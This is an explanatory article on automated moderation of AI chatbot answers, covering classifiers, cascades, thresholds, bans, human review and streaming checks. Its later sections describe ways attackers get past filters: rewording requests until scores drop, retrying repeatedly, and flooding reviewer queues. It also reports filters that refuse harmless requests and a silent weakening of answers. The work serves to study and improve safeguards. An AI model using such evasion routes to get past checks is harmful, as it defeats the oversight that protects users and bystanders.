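# Automated remediation in AI content moderation: when systems should act without human review

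## What can a system do with a flagged answer?

Content moderation means checking what people write or see on an online service against the service's rules, and acting on violations. It developed on forums and social networks, but AI chatbots need it too, because a model such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude can produce text that helps someone write malware or harms the person reading it. Both companies automatically check what users ask and what the models answer. When a check finds something suspicious, it raises a *flag*, a signal that a request, an answer or an account may break a rule. The service's response is the *remediation*, which can range from a short warning to a police report. Usually no person reviews the case before the system acts, because users expect a reply within seconds.

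### One exchange, from prompt to reply

Suppose a graduate student asks a chatbot how to keep a bacterial toxin stable for a lab experiment. The question is probably innocent, though a poisoner could ask it too.

The service checks the prompt before the model writes anything. It usually uses a *classifier*, a model that scores text or images for a given kind of harm, and it can run several at once. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page about the company's most capable public models, describes classifiers that run on every request and check everything that enters the model with it, such as files, search results and stored memory. So if the student attaches a toxicology paper, the paper can trigger a block even when the typed question would have passed.

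If the prompt passes, the model starts to answer, but it may still decline because it was trained to refuse certain requests. A billing guide from Anthropic distinguishes this from a classifier block. Both reach a developer's software with the label "refusal", and a further field names the classifier if one was responsible. The distinction matters when fixing a mistake because a company can adjust a classifier without retraining the model.

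More checks run while the text is appearing on screen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it writes. If the classifiers predict harmful content, the system pauses the text while a separate check examines it, then either resumes or ends the response. OpenAI reserves this process for higher-risk uses.

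All conversations go through a different pair of checks. A fast classifier tests only whether the topic falls under biology and chemistry or under cybersecurity. It passes any matches to a slower model, the "safety reasoner", which classifies the answer against a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. Using a low-compute classifier to screen everything and a more accurate one to check suspicious items is called a *cascade*. The student's question would almost certainly trip the topic classifier, so the result would depend on the reasoner.

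Some checks come later and cover the whole account. Twenty questions about toxins in a week may look suspicious even if each one looks harmless. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries, which can reveal misuse that is visible only in aggregate. According to an OpenAI help page, a high volume of risky-looking biology or cybersecurity requests on some of its models can trigger extra checks on all later requests from the account, whatever their subject, so the student might wait longer for help with a cover letter.

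### Scores, thresholds and mistakes

A classifier gives each item a score, say from 0 to 1, and the system acts on items that score above a *threshold*. Ideally the scores are *calibrated*, so that about 80% of the items scored 0.8 are harmful, for example. A *false positive* is a harmless item that the system treats as harmful, and a *false negative* is a harmful item that it lets through. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

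How this works out in practice depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of all items that are truly harmful. A test in OpenAI's system card supplies some real error rates. The biosecurity group SecureBio sent Astra, with its safeguards on, a mixture of harmful and benign requests. The system refused 82.9% of the harmful requests and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. Now suppose that 1 in 1,000 biology requests is harmful (an invented figure, for illustration) and count every refusal as a flag. Out of 100,000 requests the result would be:

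| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 83 | 17 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless | 4,695 (false positives) | 95,205 | 99,900 |
| Total | 4,778 | 95,222 | 100,000 |

*Recall* is the share of harmful items that the system flags, here 83 out of 100. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 83 out of 4,778, or under 2%. A system that scores respectably on both harmful and benign test questions would therefore be wrong about 98 of every 100 times it stepped in. Precision in real use could well be higher, since the benign questions in a safety test may not resemble ordinary traffic, and most people's biology questions are clearly harmless. But precision falls as harm becomes rarer. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 66.2% of the harmful requests and allowed 99% of the benign ones. At the same base rate, it would let through 17 more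 harmful requests than Astra and wrongly refuse about 3,700 fewer harmless ones.

Operators of such a system don't see the full table. They can calculate precision by reviewing the flagged items, but the 17 false negatives are among 95,222 unflagged items. To estimate recall, they have to search a sample of those items or build a test set.

### The responses, from mild to severe

A system can respond to a flagged answer in several ways, which differ in how fast they must happen, whether anyone can undo them, and who would notice a mistake.

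| Response | How fast | Can anyone undo it? | Who notices a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | At once | No, once the user has read the answer | Often nobody, or a victim much later |
| Warn | Seconds to days | Mostly, though a record may remain | The user |
| Redact or rewrite | Before the text appears | Yes, if the provider kept the original | Perhaps nobody, unless a label marks the change |
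| Fall back to another model | Seconds | Yes, by switching back | The user, if a notice appears |
| Block | Before or during the answer | Yes, by a retry or a corrected filter | The user |
| Pause the conversation | Seconds; for an agent, before its next action | Usually | The user |
| Ban the account | Hours or days will often do | Sometimes, on appeal | The user, and anyone who relies on the account |
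| Tell a third party | Minutes if a life is at risk | No | The user, perhaps only when the police call |

A system can allow a flagged item but keep the flag on record, where it can count towards later decisions about the account. Warnings draw on the same kind of record. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024, named after the EU's Digital Services Act, describes an automatic system that tracks each account's violations and sends messages about possible termination.

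A system can redact part of an answer, such as a phone number, or rewrite more of it. A provider can also influence the answer before the model writes it. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, for example, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that precedes the user's message. Mistakes in these interventions are hard to catch because the reader sees only the altered version. In June 2026, Anthropic deliberately weakened Claude Fable 5's answers to some requests about building frontier AI models without telling users. The company estimated that this would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). A researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model was bad at the task or Anthropic had weakened the answer, and so had little reason to complain. After protests, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that these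 requests would visibly fall back to another model instead.

*Fallback* means giving a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic currently sends flagged biology requests from Fable to Claude Opus 5, and flagged cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice and a label on the answer, and can switch back, although the same message may trigger the check again. The notice makes errors much easier to find. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes how the question "What is protein?" caused a downgrade, which the writer was able to notice and report. The same question later got a normal reply.

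When a system blocks an answer, the user gets nothing, or only the part that appeared before the block. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning, with no fallback. A wrongful block mostly wastes some of the user's time, but occasionally it also costs money, because Anthropic charges for certain requests that it blocks before any output, in the categories where it reports its lowest false positive rates.

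A pause ranks above a block because it stops the whole conversation, even though it is often easier to undo. It matters most for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as editing files or moving data. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause a conversation when it detects a severe problem. In some products, the user then reads an explanation and decides whether to resume, but a conversation stopped through the API (the interface that outside developers use) cannot restart. OpenAI concedes that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes, because it runs in parallel with the agent.

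A ban affects every future request, and its details determine how much damage a mistaken one does. According to OpenAI's developer documentation for GPT-5, repeated high-risk requests bring an error and a warning email, and if they continue past a set period, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access. A business can attach an identifier to each of its users so that OpenAI can block one person without blocking the rest. But the same documentation states that OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, which seems strange for a system with false positives. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a gentler process for its cyber models, with a temporary loss of access, and human review and warnings before an individual user is cut off. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* mentions a step short of a ban, in which the company applies more sensitive filters to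 repeat violators and removes the filters after a period of few or no violations.

The most severe response is to alert someone outside the service. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. In rare cases when a teenager is in acute distress, it may alert parents who have linked their account to the teenager's. It reports child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American non-profit. Unlike the loss of an account, these disclosures cannot be reversed on appeal.

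### Where people come in

Sending a flagged case to a human reviewer is called *escalation*. In *review before action*, the reviewer decides before the remediation takes effect. For example, when a classifier identifies potential child sexual abuse material in images or video uploaded to OpenAI, the system removes it temporarily and a moderator looks at it. OpenAI removes it permanently and reports it only if the moderator judges it illegal. The automatic step is reversible and gives the moderator time to decide on the irreversible one. This is a sensible way to divide the work wherever a temporary hold does little harm.

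In *review after action*, the system acts at once and a person checks the action later, on appeal or as part of a sample. OpenAI generally lets users appeal account terminations, and a human agent reviews the appeal. One decision can combine the two arrangements. At OpenAI, people typically judge the individual violations that may lead to a termination, while software counts them and sends the warnings.

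People can also set or audit the rules without deciding individual cases. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a deliberately broad biology classifier, then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate safeguarded content from allowed content. Experts inside and outside the company advised on the changes. An expert who writes an exception for toxin storage never sees the student's question, but determines how the system handles every question like it. The drawback is delay. Anthropic's help page dates the updated classifier to 6 August 2026, about two months after the launch. OpenAI audits its classifiers by having human raters periodically check their outputs, and uses the results to find weak spots. This helps future users more than the people whose cases were checked.

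Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, advises in *GENSEC02-BP01 Implement guardrails to mitigate harmful or incorrect model responses* that human review be reserved for the most critical answers, because it takes the longest and gives the greatest confidence. AWS offers no data for the claim about confidence. Human review can also intrude on privacy, because the reviewer has to read a conversation that may be very private. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reported that security chiefs at eight large financial institutions spent months negotiating with Anthropic over this, including "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look".

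### How this differs from moderating social media

Much of what researchers know about moderation comes from social media and only partly applies to AI services. On a social network, one person writes a post for others to see, and the platform tends to step in after they have seen it. Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, compared the two media feature by feature and observed that AI services moderate content before the user sees it, and less visibly. Fallback notices have since made some of this moderation visible. Appel considers most of the differences to be matters of degree for regulation, which may be right, but they are more than that for finding mistakes.

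Unlike a social network, an AI provider moderates content that its own model produced. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) argues that control over both generation and moderation probably makes AI moderation significantly more effective than social media moderation. It certainly gives the provider more options, such as replacing a flagged answer with one from a weaker model, which a social network cannot do with a user's post. But control over the output doesn't help the provider tell whether the student is a poisoner. The same paper adds that it is uncertain whether AI companies have the liability protections that social media companies do, and that this pushes them towards caution. More caution would normally mean more false positives.

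The exchange is also private. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* explains that other people can report a ChatGPT conversation if someone has shared it, but other users can't see an unshared one. A user who wanted a harmful answer and got it is unlikely to complain, so outsiders who want to measure the errors have to search for them. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues, chosen for its neutral tone. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. The study also found unannounced changes, such as a jump in GPT-4.1's refusals of Israel-related content in August 2025. This method can find wrongful refusals of harmless text, but not the harmful answers that real users received.

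Human review also makes the user wait. Social media companies have long combined automatic systems with human moderators, who can review a doubtful post while it stays up or stays hidden. Dai and colleagues point out that people are not part of the system when an AI service generates its content. A reviewer who needs an hour can still decide on a ban, but an hour's delay is close to a refusal for the student with a toxin in the fridge.

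Some parts of AI services work like social media, such as shared chats, public forums and stores for customised chatbots. Official transparency figures tend to focus on these parts. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai subject to that law, so its numbers are a poor guide to how often the company's filters intervene in private conversations.

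## When does a human check cost more than it saves?

A human reviewer can catch an automatic system's mistakes, but review takes time, costs money and introduces new mistakes. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely the flagged item is to be harmful and how bad each kind of error would be. Decision theory turns these factors into a rule for when to use human review.

### The rule without a reviewer

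Take a system that can either act on an item or allow it. The item is harmful with probability *p*. Acting on a harmless item costs *F*, allowing a harmful one costs *M*, and correct decisions cost nothing. Acting is wrongful with probability 1 − *p*, so it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Allowing has an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is therefore cheaper when

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If acting on a harmless item is as bad as missing a harmful one, the system should act when the probability that an item is harmful exceeds 50%. If a miss is 99 times worse, the threshold falls to 1%, and the system should act on many items that are almost certainly harmless.

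Banks often refuse card payments that are probably legitimate. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives an example in which refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20, refusing a fraudster is worth $20, and approving an honest payment earns 2% of its value. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. By the same logic, an AI service should need less certainty to act on content about nerve agents than on insults.

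### Adding a reviewer who is always right

Now suppose the system can also send the item to a perfect reviewer at a cost of *r*. Review beats allowing when *r* is less than *pM*, and it beats acting when *r* is less than (1 − *p*)*F*. So review is the best option between

*p* = *r*/*M* and *p* = 1 − *r*/*F*.

Machine learning researchers call this a *reject option*, because the classifier declines to decide. C. K. Chow devised the basic rule. In the version in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), every error costs 1, and the classifier hands over a case when the probability of its best guess is at most 1 minus the cost of handing over. At a cost of 0.1, it keeps only the cases where it is more than 90% sure. A survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), notes that the option is useful only if this cost is below 0.5, since random guessing on a yes-or-no question is wrong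 only half the time. When the two errors have different costs, the limit becomes *FM*/(*F* + *M*). This is always less than *F*, so review is never better than automatic action if it costs more than the wrongful action it might prevent.

Two examples show how much depends on *F*. Suppose a review costs $2 (five minutes of someone's time at $24 an hour) and a miss costs $1,000. These costs are illustrative.

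| | Blocked reply | Banned account |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrongful action (*F*) | $0.50 | $500 |
| With no reviewer, act above | 0.05% | 33.3% |
| Review is best between | Never | 0.2% and 99.6% |

Reviewing 100 replies costs $200, while wrongly blocking all 100 costs $50, so the service should block them without review. If an account has a 10% chance of being harmful, the expected cost is $100 for leaving it open and $450 for banning it, while asking the perfect reviewer costs $2.

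### Reviewers make mistakes and users have to wait

Suppose instead that the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time in each direction, and so clears a tenth of the harmful accounts and bans a tenth of the harmless ones. The expected cost of reviewing a possible ban is now 2 + 0.1 × 1,000*p* + 0.1 × 500(1 − *p*), or 52 + 50*p*. Leaving the account open still costs 1,000*p* and banning it costs 500(1 − *p*), so review is best only between about 5.5% and 81.5%. The band keeps shrinking as reviewers get worse:

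| Reviewer's error rate in each direction | Review of a ban is best between |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2% and 99.6% |
| 10% | 5.5% and 81.5% |
| 20% | 11.3% and 66.3% |
| 30% | 17.9% and 53.5% |

The reviewer's pay has very little to do with this. If the reviewer with a 10% error rate worked for free, the band would be 5.3% to 81.8%. Review does badly at the lower end because most of the accounts under review are harmless. Of 1,000 accounts that each have a 1% chance of being harmful, about 10 are harmful, and the reviewer bans 9 of those along with 99 harmless ones. The total cost is $52,500, compared with $10,000 for ignoring all 1,000 flags. A reviewer who knew that 99% of such flags were false could demand stronger evidence before banning anyone, which would help, but more harmful accounts would then stay up.

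Doctors have the same problem with imperfect diagnostic tests. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) explains two thresholds for the probability of disease, which Pauker and Kassirer introduced. Below the first, even a positive test would not justify treatment, and above the second, even a negative test would not justify withholding it. The formulas for these thresholds give the same 5.3% and 81.8% for the ban. De Rooij and colleagues add that a costly or risky test may not be worth doing even between the thresholds, especially near the lower one.

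Delay also has a cost. If waiting for a reviewer is as bad for the student with the toxin as a refused reply, then review costs an innocent user as much as a block does, and the service also has to pay the reviewer. Blocking the reply is then better than reviewing it first, however large *F* is. A ban can usually wait, because the service can suspend the account in the meantime. If the suspension costs an innocent user $20, the lower edge of the perfect reviewer's band rises from 0.2% to about 2.2%, and the upper edge hardly moves. If the account stays open during the review, the cost of waiting falls on anyone a harmful user hurts before the reviewer gets to the case.

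### Ten million exchanges a day

These bands only help if *p* is known, and for rare harms it is usually much lower than people expect. For example, a service might handle 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. If its classifier has 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.05%, which is very good, it flags 95 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones, so its precision is about 1.9%. At five minutes per flag, review takes about 425 hours a day, or about 53 eight-hour shifts without breaks.

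If the flags are candidates for a ban, reviewing them all would be worthwhile with a perfect reviewer, who would cost about $10,000 a day and prevent $95,000 of harm. A reviewer with a 10% error rate would ban about 85 of the harmful users, preventing about $85,000 of harm, but would also ban 500 harmless ones, at a cost of $250,000. With that reviewer, the service would do better to ignore the flags or review only those with the highest scores. If the remediation is a blocked reply, the service should block all 5,095 without review, because the wrongful blocks cost only about $2,500.

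Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through a similar case in computer security. On a small network, a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 made about 98% of alarms false. He believed, but did not test, that by then "no-one will bother to care when the alarm goes off". This suggests that low precision wastes reviewers' time and also makes them worse at the job.

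Better recall does little for precision. If the classifier in the example caught all 100 harmful exchanges, precision would rise only from 1.9% to 2.0%, whereas halving the false positive rate would raise it to 3.7%. A cascade reduces false positives by using a second classifier to check the first one's flags. If the second classifier clears 95% of the false flags and keeps 95% of the true ones, about 250 false flags and 90 true ones remain. Precision rises to about 27%, and review time falls from 425 hours a day to 28. The average flag is then well within the range where even the fallible reviewer is worth having. The second classifier has to make different mistakes from the first, though, because if both react to the word "toxin", most of the false flags will remain.

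### When a score is not a probability

Chow's rule needs a probability, but a classifier's score often isn't a true probability. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and handovers when the probability estimates are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes.

A common reason for wrong estimates is that developers train or test a classifier on a mixture with far more harm than real traffic has. Elkan proves a formula for correcting this. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. If half the training items were harmful, the corrected odds are the original odds times *b*/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the real base rate. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the corrected probability is about 0.1%. That is still enough to justify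 blocking a reply in the example above, but too little to justify asking even a perfect reviewer about a ban.

The other common reason is overconfidence. Researchers often measure it by the *expected calibration error*. They sort predictions into groups by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and average the gaps. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured this error for 12 models on up to about 1,400 items from seven public safety benchmarks. Roughly half the items were harmful. Six of the models were general-purpose open models, four were guards, which are trained specifically for moderation, and two served as reference points.

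All six general-purpose models were overconfident. A correction called *temperature scaling*, which divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant, reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. For Llama-3.1-8B the constant was about 9, so the correction lowered a stated confidence of 99% to about 62%. The correction takes little compute, but someone must label examples to fit it, and those examples need to resemble real traffic or have their base rate corrected.

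*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that the guard models Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best classifiers it tested but had less reliable confidence estimates. It also counted the wrong answers that each model gave with more than 90% confidence. These errors are the worst kind for a system that sends only uncertain cases to people, because no reviewer will see them.

### Choosing what the reviewer sees

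Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a system will choose the right cases for review. A classifier that is right 70% of the time and always states a confidence of 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores give no clue about which answers to check. What matters here is whether the model is less confident when it is wrong. Hu tested this by supposing that a human reviewed the half of the items on which each model was least confident, and measuring the error rate on the other half. Four of the results, with each model's error rates:

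| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Overall error rate | Error rate on the half left to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 46.4% | 33.2% |

Sending items to human review cut Qwen's error rate on the remaining items by about two thirds, but OLMo's by less than a quarter, even though OLMo's calibration error was the lowest of the five models in the main ranking and almost as low as Qwen's. Temperature scaling can't fix this because it doesn't change the order of the scores. No large service could review half its traffic, so the useful part of the score ranking is the extreme end, where 1,400 test items provide little evidence.

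In the same data, the best moderator depends on how common harmful items are and how the two kinds of error are weighted. Hu compares models by (1 − π)FA + πλMiss, where π is the share of items that are harmful, λ is the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm, and FA and Miss are the false-alarm and miss rates. Qwen does best in most conditions. But when at most 5% of items are harmful and the errors count equally, OLMo does best because it raises few false alarms, even though it misses over half of the harmful items. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, Qwen is ahead again when 5% of items are harmful.

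The formula can also compare a filter with no filter at all. With a base rate of 1 in 100,000 and the blocked-reply weighting, where a miss is 2,000 times as bad as a false alarm, flagging nothing scores 0.02 and OLMo scores about 0.11, which is worse. Every model in the benchmark would do more harm than good at its default setting. However, real traffic contains fewer trick questions than a safety benchmark, and these are mostly small models that are well behind the best available. Small changes in the setup also matter, since swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" raised OLMo's false alarm rate on one benchmark from 3% to 73%.

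A model's confidence shows which posts it may get wrong, but the reviewer may get the same posts wrong. *Learning to defer* tries to account for both by training a system on past cases that include the model's answer, the human's answer and the correct answer. The system learns to send a case to the human only when the human is more likely to be right. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of such systems, uses content moderation as its example. If a model is 70% sure about a post in Tagalog slang, for instance, and the available reviewer is right about such posts 60% of the time, the model should keep the case. The standard version treats all errors as equally bad, so a moderation service would need to weight them by the harm they do.

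Reviewers' performance also changes during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose false alarm rate rose from about 17% in the early morning to 28% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks a reviewer's recent results and sends that reviewer fewer cases when accuracy drops. It beat the standard method on three tasks, including hate speech detection, but the experts were simulated. A real service would often find out much later, or never, whether its reviewer was right.

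*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of escalation in moderation. In it, seven language models judged 1,680 English texts from a dataset published by OpenAI, and nine judged 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. The videos are closer to social media than to chatbots. Each model could answer yes, no, "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". A much simpler model then estimated how likely the answer was to be right, using the probabilities of the possible answers, the language model's stated confidence and whether it had chosen an inconclusive option. If the estimate was too low, the case went to a person.

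This worked well on the texts. With GPT-4o-mini, it cut escalations from 331 under the best simple confidence measure to 148, and the reported cost from $132 to $38. The video results were mixed. GPT-4o-mini's cost fell from $37 to $22, but two of the open models showed no gain, and each video test included only 45 errors by the language model. Bachar and colleagues also found that asking the models to reason step by step made them more confident without making their confidence more accurate.

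The study's dollar figures need some care because its formula counts the value of catching an error twice. It adds a cost for every error that slips through and also subtracts a credit for every error a reviewer catches. Elkan warned about this sort of mistake, in which a cost table measures different entries from different starting points. Trusting GPT-4o-mini on every text cost $127 for 150 errors, or about 85 cents each, and a review cost 0.64 times as much as an error. The 148 reviews alone would cost about $80, so $38 can't be the full cost. The drop in escalations is better evidence that the method helps. The cost ratio also limits what the study can show about dangerous content. A system should rarely send a text to a reviewer if a mistake costs only about one and a half times as much as a review, but in the ban example a miss costs 500 times as much.

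Distinguishing between the two inconclusive answers may be as useful as the savings. A case with missing evidence needs an experienced reviewer, but if the rule is unclear, someone needs to rewrite it, which could settle thousands of future cases at once.

Human review also depends on a reviewer being free. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook figures for 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts a month per reviewer. It describes the usual practice as setting two fixed thresholds. The system removes posts that score above the higher one, approves those below the lower one and sends the rest to reviewers. Fixed thresholds work badly because the number of posts and the number of reviewers on duty both vary. The queue grows on busy days, and on quiet days reviewers sit idle while the system makes mistakes they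 could have caught.

A system deciding whether to request a human review should count the delay that the review would cause for the cases behind it. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) prove that the best policy sends a case to an expert only if the expected cost of the model's error exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of the added congestion. The threshold therefore changes with the backlog, and the same flag might deserve a review when the queue is short but not when it is long. In their tests on medical exam questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when experts could finish each case before the next one arrived, but a large difference when cases piled up.

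Review also produces labels, a benefit the simple formula leaves out. If a system allows an item without review, it usually gets no evidence of whether that was a mistake. A few lucky early results can lead it to treat a type of content as safe and stop sending it for review. Saketos and colleagues address this by having the system assume the worst about any type of case that experts have rarely checked, so it keeps sending those cases to them until it has enough evidence. Lykouris and Weng reserve one place in the queue for a post whose label would be especially informative. Some reviews are therefore worth doing even when they cost more than they save on the case itself. But picking items at random will seldom find rare misses. In the example with 10 million exchanges, the classifier misses five a day, and a reviewer who checked 10,000 random unflagged exchanges every day would find one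 about every 200 days.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The values of *F* and *M* are unknown, and it is hard to compare a lost account with an injured stranger. But Elkan notes that costs need not be in money, and in the rule without a reviewer only their ratio matters, so one can ask how many wrongful bans would be as bad as one missed poisoner. People still struggle to answer consistently. De Rooij and colleagues report calculated thresholds for treating tuberculosis of around 2–3%, while most doctors say they wouldn't treat below a probability of 20–50%. This may be partly because doctors mind causing a death through unnecessary treatment more than failing to prevent one. They aren't obviously wrong, and the formula can't settle whether they are. Some conclusions, however, hold for almost any choice of costs. For example, whatever a miss costs, reviewing a reply before blocking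 it isn't worthwhile unless a wrongful block costs more than the review.

The blocking threshold is harder to set when a missed request could lead to a catastrophe. *M* is an average over all missed requests, so a one-in-a-million chance of $1 billion in damage gives the $1,000 used above. If the chance were one in a thousand, *M* would be $1 million, and the service should block any reply with more than about a 1 in 2 million chance of being harmful. A randomly chosen exchange in the example has a 1 in 100,000 chance, so the service should block everything. Nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe well enough to choose between the two answers. Such low scores are also hard to check, because showing with 95% confidence that a group of items is harmful less than once in a million takes about 3 million labelled items without a single harmful one. A more workable approach is to fix a limit,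 such as the number of reviews a day or the share of harmless requests that the service may block, and then catch as much harm as possible within it. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* includes methods that maximise performance under a cap on handovers. Choosing the limit is still a value judgement, but it is expressed as a number that people can debate.

Attackers can reword their requests until the score drops, which breaks the assumption in Elkan's correction that harmful items look the same after the base rate changes. They can also retry. If a classifier catches 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Checks on the whole account therefore matter, since 19 blocked attempts are strong evidence about the twentieth. Attackers can also use up the reviewers' time. Sending another 5,000 borderline requests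 a day would take very little effort and roughly double the 425 hours of work. Once the queue is full, the system has to decide without reviewers, which may be what the attacker wanted.

Finally, the formula adds up losses that fall on different people. The blocked student bears *F*, the company pays for the review, and *M* may fall on someone who has never used the service. A company that counts only its own losses will choose different thresholds from one that counts everybody's. Bachar and colleagues estimated the cost of an error from the customers a business would lose, so an error that harms only a bystander would cost nothing unless customers left over it. The total also doesn't show how errors are distributed. Five thousand false flags a day are a minor nuisance if they fall on random users but a serious one if they fall on the same few hundred toxicologists. Hu reports no error rates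 by group or dialect, so a deployer can't tell from the benchmark which model's mistakes are distributed more fairly.

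## How does a system block an answer while it is being written?

A language model writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of one) at a time, and most chatbots show the text as it is written. If a service checks the answer only at the end, either the user has to wait for the whole answer or any harmful text is already on the screen. To avoid both problems, the service has to start checking before the answer is complete.

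### Scoring an unfinished answer

A *streaming classifier* updates its score as the answer grows. *FreoStream* (2026) describes the usual form, in which the classifier takes the user's prompt, the text so far and the newest token at each step, and the system either continues the answer or blocks it. The main difficulty is that the classifier has no access to later tokens. For example, "To keep the toxin stable, you should first" might lead to a recipe, or to advice to call the university's safety office.

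The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers estimates, at every token, how likely the whole answer is to turn out harmful (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). If the estimate passes a threshold at any point, the system stops the answer.

Training such a forecaster is awkward because the labels apply to whole conversations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give the example of two answers with the same harmless opening, only one of which turns harmful. Ordinary training pushes the classifier to score the shared opening at 50%, although nothing in it is harmful. Their solution gives the error at each token a weight of

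*w* = exp(*z*/τ) / (the sum of exp(*z*/τ) over the whole answer),

where *z* is the classifier's score at that token, in log odds, and τ is a constant, which they set to 1. Tokens with low scores then count for almost nothing, so the classifier can rate the opening as harmless and raise its score when the recipe starts. A confident alarm in a harmless answer counts heavily, as it should, because a single alarm ends the answer.

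Longer answers are more likely to be stopped by mistake because each token is another chance for a false alarm. Sharma and colleagues estimated that an average answer on Claude.ai ran to about 607 tokens. If each token had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a false alarm, the system would wrongly stop about 0.6% of harmless answers of that length. Scores on neighbouring tokens aren't independent, but the example shows why one odd word shouldn't be enough to stop an answer. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens during training, and in use they keep a running average that favours recent tokens. Averaging over many more tokens made the classifier worse.

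The system also has to stop an answer before the user sees harmful text. Sharma and colleagues checked this on 10,000 answers to attacks. For each answer that the output classifier caught, they took the part that would have been visible before the stream stopped and asked a language model whether it was already harmful. It was in 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attacks. Late stops were therefore a smaller problem than the 3.3% of attacks that the system didn't block at all.

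### Holding text back or taking it back

A service can reduce these leaks by delaying the text until it has been checked. Suppose a model writes 60 tokens a second and an answer has 600 tokens. Not counting the time the check takes, a user would wait ten seconds to see any text if the service checked the whole answer first, but about half a second if it checked and released one 30-token sentence at a time.

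| Method | Delay before the first words | What a user may see of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Check the finished answer, then show it | About 10 seconds | Nothing, if the check catches it |
| Check and release each sentence | About half a second | Earlier sentences that passed |
| Show each token, stop at an alarm | Almost none | Everything before the alarm |
| Show everything, retract later | None | Possibly all of it |

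Developers' documents mostly favour holding text back until it has been checked. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, a guide to its toolkit for outside developers, makes checking the full answer the default and calls streaming "fast but less safe". AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that buffers one or more chunks and scans them before release. *SentGuard* (2026) argues that single tokens carry too little meaning, which makes decisions unstable and causes frequent false positives, that a check on the full answer comes too late, and that the sentence is therefore the right unit to check. Anthropic's averaging also addresses the instability of token-level decisions.

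A classifier can be unreliable even when it judges the full answer. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) collects results on six benchmarks for four open guard models that judge finished answers. The models' average F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 62.3 to 81.4 out of 100. One of them, Llama Guard 4, scored 88.9 on one benchmark and 42.5 on another.

With retraction, the system shows text immediately, checks it afterward, and removes it if it is harmful. When Microsoft introduced such a mode for its Azure OpenAI service in 2023, it warned that users might receive harmful passages that the normal filter would have stopped, and it restricted the mode to approved customers. Retraction seems a poor remedy for dangerous instructions, since anyone who wants them can save the text as it arrives. It is more useful when the harm comes from text staying in view, such as an insult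 in a homework app.

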